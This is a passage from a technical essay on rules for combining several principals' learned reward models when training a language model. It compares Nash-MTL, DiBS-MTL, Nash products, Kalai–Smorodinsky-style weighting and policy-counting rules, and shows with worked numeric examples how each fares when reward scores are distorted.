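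One-step DiBS-MTL was not invariant to the peg transformation. Its success rate fell by 0.19, more than four standard errors. Failing at peg insertion alone could have lowered the rate by at most 0.1, so the transformation must have harmed performance on other tasks too.

Divergence isn't a measure of invariance either. The plain sum isn't even scale-free, yet it never diverged. Nash-MTL's failures look more like numerical trouble.

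### A test with two losses

Murthy and colleagues also ran a test closer to the theory, using two nonconvex losses with two parameters. They replaced the first loss with its fourth power, again keeping the sign. From several starting points, both the one-step and multi-step versions of DiBS-MTL reached the same solutions before and after the transformation, while Nash-MTL's solutions shifted towards the first task.

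The difference between the two bargaining rules can't explain the shift, because for two losses the exact Nash update and one-step DiBS-MTL have the same direction at every point. The transformation also doesn't change the length of the exact Nash update. The shift must therefore have come from how the software computed or applied the update.

IMTL-G's results support this. Its update has equal projections onto all the normalised gradients, so with two losses it also points in the same direction as one-step DiBS-MTL's. Murthy and colleagues say that IMTL-G can be invariant in principle, but report that its solutions also changed in this test. One possible reason is that its weights sum to 1, so the length of its update depends on the lengths of the gradients, which a transformation can change.

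### Images and molecules

Other experiments used three datasets to check whether the methods work well with ordinary losses. NYU-v2 has 1,449 indoor images and three tasks: labelling objects, estimating depth and estimating the orientation of surfaces. Cityscapes contains street scenes and has only the first two tasks. QM9 contains about 130,000 molecules, and the network predicts 11 properties of each.

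The table gives the average percentage by which each method does worse than separate networks. Lower is better, and a negative number means sharing a network helped. Each figure averages three runs.

| Method | Who ran it | NYU-v2 | Cityscapes | QM9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MTL | Navon and colleagues | −4.04 | **6.82** | **62.0** |
| Nash-MTL | Murthy and colleagues | −3.98 | 25.30 | 165.12 |
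| One-step DiBS-MTL | Murthy and colleagues | −4.11 | 29.10 | 71.83 |
| Ten-step DiBS-MTL | Murthy and colleagues | **−4.74** | 23.34 | 67.37 |
| Plain sum | Navon and colleagues | 5.59 | 22.60 | 177.6 |
| Plain sum | Murthy and colleagues | 3.06 | 87.64 | 167.16 |

On NYU-v2, one-step DiBS-MTL and Nash-MTL are practically tied, and taking ten steps per round helps slightly. On Cityscapes, the two research groups got very different scores for the same method, so small differences between methods are hard to interpret. Cityscapes has only two losses, so the gap between 25.30 and 29.10 can't come from the exact rules prescribing different directions.

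The strangest results are on QM9, where DiBS-MTL beat Nash-MTL by more than 90 points in Murthy and colleagues' experiments. Navon and colleagues' own score for Nash-MTL is better than any DiBS-MTL score. Murthy and colleagues' Nash-MTL run scored almost exactly the same as their plain sum, with nearly the same errors on the individual properties, so the Nash weights seem to have had almost no effect in that run.

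One-step DiBS-MTL doesn't have to solve for any weights, which is a clear practical advantage. It took 819 minutes to train on NYU-v2, compared with 1,031 for Nash-MTL. Ten-step DiBS-MTL scored better but took 1,799 minutes, more than twice as long as the one-step version.

### How the software can lose the invariance

Nash-MTL only approximates the solution of GᵀGα = 1/α. It first minimises the sum of the gains while keeping each loss's weight times its gain at or above 1. The solution is exact if all these products equal 1, which Navon and colleagues report often happens. If some don't, the approximation isn't scale-free, because lengthening one gradient makes that party's gain count for more in the sum. Further rounds of calculation can improve the weights. Navon and colleagues used up to 20 in most experiments, but only one for the robot tasks, to save time.

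The invariance can fail in other ways in Navon's official code, *nash mtl* (2022). Before solving, the program divides all the inner products between gradients by one common number, which helps when all the gradients grow together but not when one becomes thousands of times longer than the rest. The program also stops once the weights change by less than a millionth in total, although the correct weight for a very long gradient can be smaller than that.

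If the solver fails, the program keeps the previous weights without warning, and these all start at 1. A run in which the solver failed from the first step would therefore minimise the unweighted sum of the losses. That would explain the QM9 result, though Murthy and colleagues don't say whether it happened.

A failure later in training could do more damage. Suppose a loss enters as its fourth power and rises from 1 to 10 after the last successful calculation. The gradient of the fourth power becomes 1,000 times longer relative to the gradient of the loss itself, but its weight stays the same, so it dominates the update. The program then shortens the update to the shared parameters to a length of at most 1, but this doesn't correct its direction, and the program doesn't shorten the updates to task-specific parameters. This could make training diverge, but the released code doesn't include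 the robot experiment, so readers can't use it to check whether that happened there. The multi-task learning library LibMTL has adapted the same code, with the same defaults of 20 rounds and a maximum length of 1.

Step length may matter even when the solver works. The exact Nash update for K losses always has length √K before any shortening, even when the gradients almost cancel. If two gradients are 170 degrees apart, the sum of the normalised gradients has length 0.17, while the Nash update has length 1.41. One-step DiBS-MTL therefore slows down near a Pareto stationary point, while Nash-MTL can overshoot unless the learning rate falls.

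Navon and colleagues' convergence theorem avoids this by using a step size that depends on the weights and on how quickly the gradients can change. A monotone transformation alters both, so under that schedule it can change the length of the step at any given point, though not its direction. Since each step starts where the last one ended, the whole path can change.

A simple experiment could separate the effect of the Nash rule from that of the solver. Before calculating the weights, a developer could divide each gradient by its own length. This would leave the exact Nash update unchanged, but the solver's input would contain only the angles between gradients, however the losses were scaled. Neither Navon and colleagues nor Murthy and colleagues report trying this on transformed losses, so the experiments don't show that the Nash rule itself is less robust than DiBS-MTL.

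## Why invariance over responses does not carry over to policies

The exact Nash update and DiBS both give the same result when a principal's whole loss undergoes any smooth increasing transformation. For a language model in training, that loss is an average over all the responses the model might give. But a reward model scores one response at a time, so any distortion in its scores is applied before the averaging, and the invariance results cover only distortions applied afterwards.

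### A policy is a lottery

Generating a response means sampling from the policy (*Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards*, 2026), so choosing a policy π means choosing a lottery over responses.

A principal who maximises expected utility values this lottery at its expected reward, J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y), where r(y) is the reward of response y. Standard training maximises this quantity minus the drift penalty.

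Suppose the reward model is right only about the ordering of responses. The developer then has g(r(y)), where g is some unknown increasing function, and calculates Σ π(y)·g(r(y)). This sum may rank policies differently from J, so the invariance does not carry over.

Suppose the clinic's true rewards for responses A, B and C are 1, 0.6 and 0. A policy that always gives B is worth 0.6, and one that gives A or C with equal probability is worth 0.5, so the clinic prefers the first. If the reward model has learned the squares of these numbers, it still ranks the three responses in the same order, but the first policy is now worth 0.36 and the second is still worth 0.5, so the ranking of the policies is reversed.

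Squaring the clinic's rewards changes the odds at which it is indifferent, as in the earlier gambles over the ibuprofen responses. Here, the chance of A (and otherwise C) falls from 60% to 36%. With three or more different rewards, only affine transformations preserve all such odds.

The ordering is enough to decide some comparisons. Moving probability from C to B, or from B to A, helps the clinic whatever the utility gaps are. But moving probability from B to both A and C helps or hurts the clinic depending on the gaps, and such changes are common in training.

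Gupta and colleagues say that distortions from learning from human feedback roughly preserve the parties' preferences. This is true of preferences between single responses, but in the example the distortion reverses the clinic's preference between two policies.

### The preferred direction changes

A language model turns internal numbers called logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the logit. To keep the example small, give each of the three responses one logit of its own. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) states the general gradient formula for training with a drift penalty. In this small case, and without the penalty, the formula says that raising the logit of response y changes the expected reward at the rate

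π(y)·(r(y) − J(π)).

So the clinic wants to raise the logits of responses whose reward is above the current average and lower the rest. If all three responses start with probability 1/3, the average reward is 0.533, and B is slightly above it. Squaring the rewards lowers the average to 0.453 and B's reward to 0.36, which is well below the average.

| Clinic's scores | Gradient on A's logit | On B's logit | On C's logit |
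|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.6, 0 | 0.156 | **0.022** | −0.178 |
| 1, 0.36, 0 | 0.182 | **−0.031** | −0.151 |

The direction oracle keeps only the direction of this gradient, which has turned by about 16 degrees. Other increasing transformations can turn it further. At the uniform policy, the ordering of the three responses is compatible with a 60-degree range of directions. The drift penalty doesn't narrow this range at the first step, because training starts at the reference policy, where the penalty is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

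The chain-rule argument for DiBS's invariance doesn't work for policies, because the transformation acts on each response's reward separately. It changes different responses' contributions to the gradient by different factors, and dividing by the gradient's length can't undo that.

The change in direction can lead to an agreement that is worse for both principals. Suppose the association scores the same responses 0, 0.6 and 1. One-step DiBS-MTL, which adds the two normalised gradients, starts from the uniform policy and moves towards always giving B. If both reward models have learned the squares of the true rewards, which keep the responses in the right order, it moves away from B and ends near an even chance of A or C. This gives each principal a true reward of about 0.5, whereas B would have given each of them 0.6.

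A cleverer rule wouldn't fix this. With the true rewards, the Pareto optimal policies are the mixtures of A and B and the mixtures of B and C. With the squared rewards, they are the mixtures of A and C. Only two policies are on both lists, always A and always C, and each of these gives one principal everything it wants. Any rule that looks only at the two orderings has to choose the same policy in both cases. It must therefore let one principal dictate, or else choose a policy that in one of the cases is worse for both than some alternative. (Shapley's theorem for two parties leaves a similar choice, but here the argument needs only three responses and a right to randomise.)

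### Favourite policies

DiBS also needs each principal's favourite option. Without a drift penalty, the clinic's favourite policy is to give A every time, and no increasing transformation changes that. But softmax never gives a response a probability of exactly 1, so raising A's logit always helps a little more. The favourite therefore lies infinitely far away in logit space, and the distance in the DiBS formula is undefined. Murthy and colleagues rule this case out by assuming every favourite exists, is finite and lies in the interior of the option space.

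A penalty brings the favourites back to a finite distance. The standard penalty is a multiple γ of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy, and the best policy is then proportional to

π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/γ).

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) concludes that, with the penalty, every optimal policy is random and can produce exactly the responses that the reference policy can. ("RLHF" is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In logit space, a principal's favourite policy is the reference policy's logits plus r/γ. Doubling a principal's rewards therefore doubles the distance between the reference policy and that principal's favourite, so DiBS gives the principal a stronger pull.

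Suppose there are two responses, the reference policy gives each half the time, and γ is 1. The clinic prefers the first response by 1 unit of reward, and the association prefers the second by 1 unit. The clinic's favourite policy then gives the first response 73% of the time, and the association's gives it 27%. If DiBS uses the log-odds as its coordinate, it picks a policy that gives the first response 50% of the time. Doubling the clinic's rewards raises its favourite to 88% and the agreement to 62%. So DiBS applied to penalised rewards isn't even invariant to scale, a worse failure than the one it was designed to fix.

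The developer would also get exactly 62% by averaging the two reward models and training on the result. With one coordinate, DiBS averages the favourites, which in log-odds are the rewards plus a constant, so it is equivalent to averaging the rewards. With more than two responses, the match is only approximate, and it is closest when the penalty is strong and the reference policy is near uniform.

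One could set a fixed limit on drift instead of penalising it at a fixed rate. The resulting policy then doesn't depend on the unit of reward, as Kallus showed for a single principal, but it still depends on the reward's shape. With the same three responses, a uniform reference policy and a limit of 0.075 on the KL divergence, the clinic's favourite policy gives B 33% of the time if the scores are 1, 0.6 and 0, and 28% if the model has learned their squares.

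Even the form of the penalty matters. The KL divergence is not symmetric, and some methods measure it from the reference policy to the new one (forward KL) instead of the usual reverse (reverse KL). *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that switching to forward KL changes the best policy in the same way as keeping reverse KL and applying a particular strictly increasing, convex transformation to the reward. For the clinic's scores, with a uniform reference policy and a penalty weight of 1, that transformation moves B from 60% of the way between C and A to about 49%, just below the coin toss. A developer who trusts only the ordering has no grounds for preferring the original scores to the transformed ones.

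*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) shows how much transforming a reward can change the trained policy. Suppose one response beats some reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. Training on raw Bradley–Terry rewards with a penalty weight of 1 multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by 10. If each reward is first replaced by the logarithm of its probability of beating the reference answer, which is an increasing transformation, the factor is 1.01. Wang and colleagues argue that the smaller factor is more sensible because a person would hardly notice the difference between two such good responses. In their experiments with a small language model, the transformed reward gave a better trade-off between win rate and drift. They tried many penalty weights, so a change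 of unit alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

### When two rewards with the same order train the same policy

*The Sign Estimator* examines how much of this matters for a method that aims to recover only the ordering of options by a varied population's average utility. It shows that fitting one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's choices can get even the sign of a difference in average utility wrong. In one example, 70% of users prefer an option by 1 unit, and the other 30% dislike it by 3 units or more. The option lowers average utility, but the fitted reward favours it.

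Their alternative, the sign estimator, fits the reward by counting how many choices it predicts correctly, ignoring how lopsided the choices are. If users' utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the response with the higher average utility wins more than half of its comparisons, so this method recovers the right order. It would still fail on the example above, where the spread is far from symmetric. If the dislike is 3 units, about 53% of choices favour the option, so the sign estimator would favour it too. In a simulation with 200 artificial users, the method reduced the share of pairs in the wrong order from about 12% to 8%.

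An appendix to the paper then considers whether the right order is enough for training, and distinguishes three cases.

- If the penalty weight is zero and the model gives deterministic outputs, two rewards with the same order lead to the same policies.
- If utility is a weighted sum of known features of a response, and the two rewards' weights are proportional, they lead to the same family of policies as the penalty weight varies.
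- For utilities in general, the same order doesn't guarantee the same policies. What survives is weaker: if the reference policy already gives better responses higher probability, then so does the trained policy under either reward.

In the second case, we can recover the gaps between scores from their ordering if there are enough responses. The main text has the safer condition, that the responses must be sufficiently dense, so that some pair of them exposes any difference between the weights. The appendix requires only that the responses' features span the whole feature space, which is too weak to guarantee that two sets of weights giving the same order are proportional. For example, suppose A, B and C have the features (1, 1), (0.6, 0.36) and (0, 0), which span both dimensions. Weights of (1, 0) produce the scores 1, 0.6 and 0, while weights of (0, 1) produce 1, 0.36 and 0. The order is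 the same, but the weights aren't proportional.

Even when the invariance holds, the family of policies is the same only "up to temperature rescaling", so the developer may have to change the penalty weight to get the same policy. For one population this is harmless, since the developer tunes the weight anyway. With two principals, each reward model has its own unknown multiplier, and one shared penalty weight can't correct both, so the developer must again choose an exchange rate between them.

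The third case guarantees very little. With a penalty weight of 1 and a uniform reference policy, the clinic's best policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 49%, 33% and 18%. Squaring the scores changes these to 53%, 28% and 19%. Both policies rank the responses correctly, but the principals would be bargaining over these differences in probability. The paper acknowledges the underlying gap in a footnote: its utilities describe definite outcomes, whereas Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities is about lotteries.

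### Where the invariance survives

The invariance does carry over when the developer chooses a single response, because the value of the choice is then the reward of that response, with no averaging. For example, DiBS could set the level of detail of a fixed answer from orderings alone, provided that the developer can justify the scale used to measure detail. Skalse and colleagues find ordinal information insufficient in a random environment. A chatbot answering one question may not face such an environment, but sampling its response also introduces randomness.

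Invariance also carries over when only two responses are possible, because any increasing transformation of two scores has the same effect as some increasing affine one, which can't reorder the lotteries between them. The principals' preferences over policies therefore stay the same, but their penalised favourites still change with the unit, as the 62% example showed.

The invariance also holds for distortions of a policy's overall value. If a principal reports g(J(π)) in place of J(π), the chain rule applies and DiBS is unaffected. This covers a principal who exaggerates when grading whole systems, but not a learned reward model or the transformed robot rewards in Murthy and colleagues' experiments.

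A developer could also make the training objective ordinal by replacing rewards with win rates. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) scores each response by the probability that it beats a random response from the reference policy, counting a tie as half a win. This score depends only on the order of the rewards, so no increasing transformation changes it. Maximising its expected value maximises the trained policy's win rate against the reference policy, according to the reward model.

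The reference policy now determines the gaps. If it gives A, B and C equally often, their scores are 0.83, 0.5 and 0.17, and B ties with the coin toss. If it gives C 80% of the time and the others 10% each, the scores are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.4, and B beats the coin toss easily. If it gives A 80% of the time and the others 10% each, the scores are 0.6, 0.15 and 0.05, and B loses. The clinic's preferences are the same throughout. Win rates are a reasonable target if the developer wants to beat the old model as often as possible, but they measure how common the worse responses were, which need not reflect how much the clinic minds them.

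### Asking about policies instead of responses

The trouble comes from averaging scores that are correct only in their order, so a mediator might instead ask principals about policies directly. It could show the clinic two versions of the assistant and ask which it prefers. The clinic's answers would describe its preferences over lotteries without relying on a reward model.

People may find lotteries over responses odd to judge, so the mediator can ask about frequencies instead. A deployed assistant answers similar questions thousands of times, so a policy also determines how often it gives each response. For example, the mediator can ask whether the clinic would rather have 100 patients receive B, or have 50 receive A and 50 receive C. By varying the split, the mediator can find where the clinic is indifferent, which here is 60 and 40. Seven yes-or-no questions are enough to find this split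 to within one percentage point.

*Sign-SZPO* (2025), the training method for unknown link functions, uses comparisons of this type. It perturbs the policy's parameters in a random direction, generates one batch of outputs from the old policy and one from the new, and asks an evaluator which batch is better. It repeats the comparison with fresh batches, then moves the parameters in the random direction or its opposite, according to the majority vote.

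That method is not purely ordinal, because the evaluator must be comparing the average reward of the two batches, and averages depend on the gaps between scores. Suppose an evaluator who makes no mistakes compares B with the coin toss between A and C. With one output from each policy, B wins half the time whatever its score is. With two outputs from each, the coin toss averages 1, 0.5 or 0 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, so B wins 75% of the comparisons if its score is 0.6 but only 25% if it is 0.36. The larger batches therefore provide information about the gap that single comparisons cannot.

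Small batches can also mislead. In an example from the *Sign-SZPO* appendix, one policy always earns a reward of 1. The other earns 2 with probability ε, and otherwise earns 5 one time in five and nothing the rest of the time. The second policy has the higher expected reward, 1 + ε. But if an error-free evaluator sees one output from each, the second policy wins only when it earns 2 or 5, which happens with probability 0.2 + 0.8ε. It loses the majority vote unless ε exceeds 3/8. Adding evaluators doesn't help, because each one still compares single outputs. Larger batches help. *Sign-SZPO* proves that the margin needed for a reliable verdict shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size, but notes that people may not be able to judge large batches accurately.

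The experiments support the method's handling of link functions. On a simulated running robot, a rival method that assumes a logistic link earned an average return of about 1,730 when that assumption was true and 1,350 when it was false. *Sign-SZPO* earned about 1,590 and 1,540 in the same two cases. But the evaluators were simulated and compared true returns, and the robot tasks involve little randomness, so the experiments hardly test the batch-size problem. The paper leaves tests on language models and with real human feedback to future work.

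### What is left for DiBS

Suppose the principals answer questions about policies, and their answers are consistent with expected utility. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern lottery theorem, their comparisons then determine each reward function up to an affine transformation. The Nash solution needs no more information than this, so the developer no longer has to worry about the error that DiBS's stronger invariance protects against.

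A mediator who can run DiBS over policies already has this information. Each entry of the clinic's gradient is π(y)·(r(y) − J(π)), and the mediator knows π(y), so dividing by it gives the rewards up to an additive constant and a positive multiplier. At the uniform policy, the entries for A, B and C are in the proportions 7 : 1 : −8, so the mediator can tell from one exact gradient direction that B's score is 60% of the way from C's to A's. If the disagreement outcome is the reference policy, the mediator can also calculate each principal's gain over it in that principal's own unit, and from those gains the Nash solution.

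This is consistent with Gupta and colleagues' proof that direction oracles can't find the Nash solution in every problem. That proof applies a non-affine transformation to a whole cost function. When every cost is an expected value, the transformed cost generally isn't one, so the mediator doesn't have to distinguish it from the original.

DiBS is more useful if the principals don't follow expected utility. Suppose the assistant recommends one of two equally good pharmacies, and the association wants each to get half of the recommendations. It prefers the even mixture to always naming either pharmacy. No reward function for single responses can express this, because the expected reward of a mixture always lies between those of its parts. This preference is over whole policies, and the policy values that represent it are unique only up to a monotone transformation, which DiBS does ignore.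 The association's favourite policy also lies in the interior of the option space, as the DiBS theorems require.

The choice of coordinate matters as much as before. If the clinic wants its partner pharmacy to get 90% of the recommendations, DiBS picks 70%, or 75% if the developer measures in log-odds.

The Nash solution may still be usable here. The developer could ask about one-off gambles between whole deployments, such as a 70% share for the coming year against a coin toss, held today, between 50% and 90%. If the principals' answers fit expected utility, they yield a cardinal utility for deployments, which the Nash solution can use. The remaining case for DiBS is principals who can say which of two deployments they prefer but can't give consistent answers about gambles between them. Gupta and colleagues mention people who follow prospect theory, in which decision-makers distort both values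 and probabilities. To serve such people, a mediator would have to get its directions from their comparisons of whole policies, because directions calculated from a reward model for single responses would bring back the original problem.

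## Rules for combining learned rewards, and the scale each needs

Developers rarely collect comparisons between whole deployments. They usually have one reward model per principal, which scores single responses. Researchers have proposed many rules for combining such models. The rules differ in which reward model errors leave the choice unchanged, and in what they use to put the principals' rewards on a common scale.

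### Weighted sums

*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) writes out the usual objective for a policy π, which is to maximise

Σᵢ wᵢ·Jᵢ(π) − f(π),

where Jᵢ is the expected reward from principal i's model, the weights wᵢ add up to 1, and f penalises drift from the reference policy. A constant added to one model's scores doesn't affect the choice, even if it differs between prompts, but doubling the scores has the same effect on the sum as doubling that principal's weight. Even doubling every model's scores matters, because it makes the penalty relatively smaller.

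*Beyond Compromise* (2026) moves the penalty into each principal's own objective, but the problem remains because the principals still share one penalty weight.

Wang and colleagues' transformed rewards can also be added. The total for a response y is Σᵢ log σ(rᵢ(y) − rᵢ*), where σ is the logistic function and rᵢ* is a reference score, by default the 85th percentile among the reference policy's responses. Maximising this total maximises the product of the probabilities that y beats the reference for each principal, so a response that one principal hates scores badly. The additive constant in each reward cancels, but the unit of each reward is still set by the labellers' noise, and the choice of reference score can change the winner. For the ibuprofen question, the summary wins if its scores are used as the reference, and the full answer wins if its scores are used instead.

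### The Nash product and its missing zero

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, train one policy for several parties and keep a record of which party made each comparison. They fit a Bradley–Terry reward model for each party, assuming that all the models share a small set of underlying features, so that each party's comparisons help to estimate the others' rewards. They then look for the policy with the largest geometric mean of expected rewards,

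(V₁·V₂·…·V_M)^(1/M),

where V_m is party m's expected reward. To guard against estimation error, they score each policy by the lowest value of this mean that is plausible given the data.

Pooling different parties' comparisons can hide a compromise that separate reward models would identify. For example, half the population gives responses A, B and C rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 1/2 and 1. In the pooled comparisons, every pair splits evenly, so the pooled model can't identify B as the compromise. With separate models, the product of the two groups' rewards is 1/4 for B and 0 for A and C.

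The geometric mean needs positive numbers with a meaningful zero, and Bradley–Terry data don't supply one. Zhong and colleagues add the same constant C₀, larger than any score the model could produce, to all the learned scores. They note that C₀ cancels from every comparison, but that a different value may lead to a different policy.

For the ibuprofen question, the constant would have to exceed 11, the association's score for the full answer. With a constant of 12, the summary has the largest product, at 300 to the full answer's 299. With a constant of 14, the full answer wins by 375 to 374. As the constant grows, the rule becomes more like a plain sum, because log(C₀ + V) is almost a straight line in V when C₀ is large. The rule also becomes sensitive to units. With a constant of 14, doubling the clinic's learned scores makes the summary win again, as it does under the sum.

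*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) proves that the product of the parties' values is essentially the only measure satisfying four axioms, but one of these assumes that each party's values have a fixed zero. It requires the ranking of two policies to depend only on the ratio between each party's values under them. Adding a constant to a party's rewards changes that ratio, although doubling them does not.

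Subtracting each party's disagreement value before multiplying the rewards cancels any added constant and turns the rule into the Nash bargaining solution. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes this value as a fallback that the designer has to specify but usually leaves implicit. The reference policy is a convenient fallback because the same reward model scores its responses, so each prompt's constant cancels.

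Zhong and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with 24 parties, three prompts and nine responses. At every sample size from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party, it came closer to the best achievable Nash product than fitting each party separately or pooling everyone's comparisons. More data didn't close the gap for the pooled models. These results are good evidence for keeping the parties separate, but they don't test the constant, because the true rewards used to score the policies contain the same constant.

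*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) applies the Nash rule to each training step of a language model. It runs Nash-MTL on top of GRPO, which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The implementation keeps each principal's weight between a minimum and a maximum for numerical stability. If one reward model's scores are very small, its correct weight may exceed the maximum, and the step would then depend on the scale of that model's scores.

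A Nash bargain can also arise without anyone calculating it. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies generative models that developers repeatedly retrain on outputs selected according to several preferences. When the preferences' favourite outputs are far apart, the share of outputs near each favourite approaches that preference's weight in the selection. These limiting shares maximise the weighted Nash product ∏ aᵢ^qᵢ, where aᵢ is the share near favourite i and qᵢ is that preference's weight. The shares match the weights less closely when the favourites are close together, since an output can then satisfy more than one preference.

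### Rules inspired by Kalai and Smorodinsky

*Beyond Predictions* (2025) adapts the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to a finite list of actions. There may be no action that gives every party the same fraction of its best possible gain, so the rule picks the action whose smallest fraction is largest. For the ibuprofen question, where giving no answer scores 0, the smaller fraction is 45% for the referral, 73% for the summary and 25% for the full answer, so the summary wins. One application is a loan decision involving a bank, an applicant and a regulator, but the designers wrote those reward functions themselves, so this application doesn't test the rule on rewards learned from comparisons.

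Developers often have a language model judge how well a plan serves a whole group, which leaves the model to decide how much each person counts. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people and rewrote each one 55 times without changing its content. Among medium- and high-quality plans, the variance of the judges' scores across rewrites was 1.87 times as large for eight travellers as for two. In one case, changing only the order in which a plan discussed three travellers raised its score from 3.5 to 5.5.

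Zheng and colleagues' method, DecompR, has the judge score plans for one traveller at a time and combines the scores ûᵢ into a weighted sum, Σ wᵢ·ûᵢ. It fixes the weights before the judge receives any plan. The method borrows from Kalai and Smorodinsky the idea that a traveller should count for more if joining the group means giving up more of an ideal solo trip. Measuring that sacrifice would require planning many extra trips, so they instead estimate how difficult each traveller is to satisfy. The weight wᵢ is proportional to exp(dᵢ/τ), where dᵢ rises with the traveller's strict requirements, milder preferences and conflicts with others, and τ controls how unequal the weights are.

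In their illustration, a traveller with four strict requirements and two preferences gets 67% of the weight, and one with only two preferences gets 9%. If the second traveller added four strict requirements, both would get 42%. Travellers who understood the rule would therefore have a reason to present their preferences as strict requirements.

This method keeps little of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. It has no disagreement point and doesn't give each traveller the same share of their best possible gain. Because it maximises a weighted sum, it needs the judge's 1-to-10 scale to mean the same thing for every traveller.

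Zheng and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter language model, using DecompR or one of three other scoring methods as the reward, and tested it on 650 travel-planning tasks. DecompR did best on both main measures.

| Reward used in training | Group utility | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| DecompR | **7.07** | **49.82** |
| One overall score | 6.50 | 46.42 |
| Fixed rubric | 6.31 | 46.61 |
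| Checklist | 6.28 | 46.23 |
| No further training | 6.17 | 48.11 |

The experiment doesn't show that the bargaining-inspired weights caused the improvement, because none of the training runs combined separate scoring with equal weights. In the rewriting test, equal weights were about as stable as DecompR's, with variance growing by a factor of 1.20 compared with 1.18. Scoring each traveller separately may therefore account for most of the benefit.

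### Counting the policies that a policy beats

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, remove the units by ranking policies. They describe a policy by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action, and measure how much a principal likes it by the share of all possible policies that are no better:

Fᵢ(π) = volume of policies π′ with Jᵢ(π′) ≤ Jᵢ(π), divided by the volume of all policies.

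For one prompt with three responses, the possible policies form a triangle, and each corner is a policy that always gives one of the responses. Fᵢ is a share of the triangle's area. The max-quantile rule picks the policy that maximises the smallest Fᵢ. A continuous version of the Borda count, a voting rule based on how many options each option beats, maximises the sum of the Fᵢ.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always gives every principal an F of at least 1/e, or about 37%, regardless of how many principals there are or how much they disagree. One such policy is the centre of the policy space, the average of all policies. For each principal, the policies exactly as good as this one form a flat cut through the centre. Branko Grünbaum proved that any such cut leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, so at least 1/e of policies are no better for that principal than the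 central one.

With three responses the guarantee is (2/3)², or 4/9, and it falls towards 1/e as the number of responses grows. No higher guarantee is possible with three responses. Suppose each of three principals dislikes a different response and is indifferent between the other two. Every policy gives some response a probability of at least 1/3, and for the principal who dislikes that response, at most 4/9 of the triangle is no better. (The paper's own example doesn't prove this, because each principal likes a different response, and the even mixture then achieves 5/9.) The central policy doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so the guarantee is only a minimum, and the max-quantile rule searches for a better policy.

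F depends only on how a principal ranks policies, so affine transformations of the rewards don't change it, but other monotone transformations can. In the earlier example, the clinic's rewards for A, B and C are 1, 0.6 and 0, and the association's are 0, 0.6 and 1. For each principal, always giving B beats 60% of policies and a coin toss between A and C beats 42%, so the max-quantile rule always gives B. If both reward models learn the squares of these rewards, always giving B appears to beat only 36% of policies and the coin toss 61%, so the rule picks the coin toss, even though both principals prefer B.

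The volume of policy space is also a strange reference for a language model. Almost all possible responses are gibberish, and a policy drawn at random would spread its probability over nearly all of them. Every principal would prefer any sensible policy to almost 100% of such policies, so the rule could barely distinguish one sensible policy from another.

Alamdari and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated inspection problem with five warehouses, only one of which the system can inspect at a time. Each principal is penalized for incidents at the warehouses it cares about, and the penalty is multiplied by a random factor that differs between principals. In one version, five principals each care about a different warehouse, and in the other, ten principals each care about a random subset. The Gini index measures inequality, with 0 meaning that all principals do equally well. The Nash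 column gives the geometric mean of the principals' returns. Both use returns rescaled to between 0 and 1 for each principal, averaged over ten random problems.

| Rule | Gini, 5 principals | Nash, 5 principals | Gini, 10 principals | Nash, 10 principals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of returns | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Best for the worst-off | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Borda | 0.023 | **0.536** | 0.103 | **0.680** |
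| Max-quantile | **0.019** | **0.536** | **0.063** | 0.647 |

The sum did badly because it almost ignored one principal, which is to be expected when the principals' units are random. A comparison with a sum or Nash product of the rescaled returns would have been more informative, since rescaling also removes the random units. Alamdari and colleagues graded the policies on rescaled returns but didn't report a rule that optimises them, so the experiment doesn't show that counting policies is better than ordinary rescaling.

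### Using only the order of responses

The remaining rules are unaffected by any monotone transformation of a principal's response scores, even one that differs between prompts. One of them starts from the quantile reward of Balashankar and colleagues, which scores each response by its probability of beating a random response from the reference policy. If ties are rare, these scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, so every principal's scores have the same average and spread, whatever the original reward model. This normalises the scores more thoroughly than setting the worst response to 0 and the best to 1, but treating the principals' scales as comparable is still a choice.

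A developer could instead use some increasing function of the quantile. For a single principal, *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that the choice among a broad family of smooth functions hardly matters when the drift penalty is weak. The policy then concentrates on the very best responses, where any such function is almost a straight line. This result is less reassuring for several principals, because a compromise usually lies well below at least one principal's top responses.

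Adding the principals' quantile rewards gives a version of the Borda count. On a finite list, the ordinary Borda count gives a response one point for each response that a principal ranks below it. The two methods produce the same ranking when the reference policy is equally likely to generate each response on the list.

Neither sum can settle the ibuprofen question. The clinic and the association rank the three responses in opposite orders, so their quantiles for any response add up to 1 and all three responses tie. Multiplying the quantiles instead favours a compromise, the response closest to the middle of the reference policy's distribution. This is the summary if the reference policy gives all three responses equally often, and the referral if it gives the referral 80% of the time and the others 10% each. If the policy may randomise, the summary in the first case ties with a coin toss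 between the referral and the full answer, which gives both principals the same expected quantile.

A maximal lottery needs no reference policy. Let M(x, y) be the share of principals who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. A lottery p over responses is maximal if

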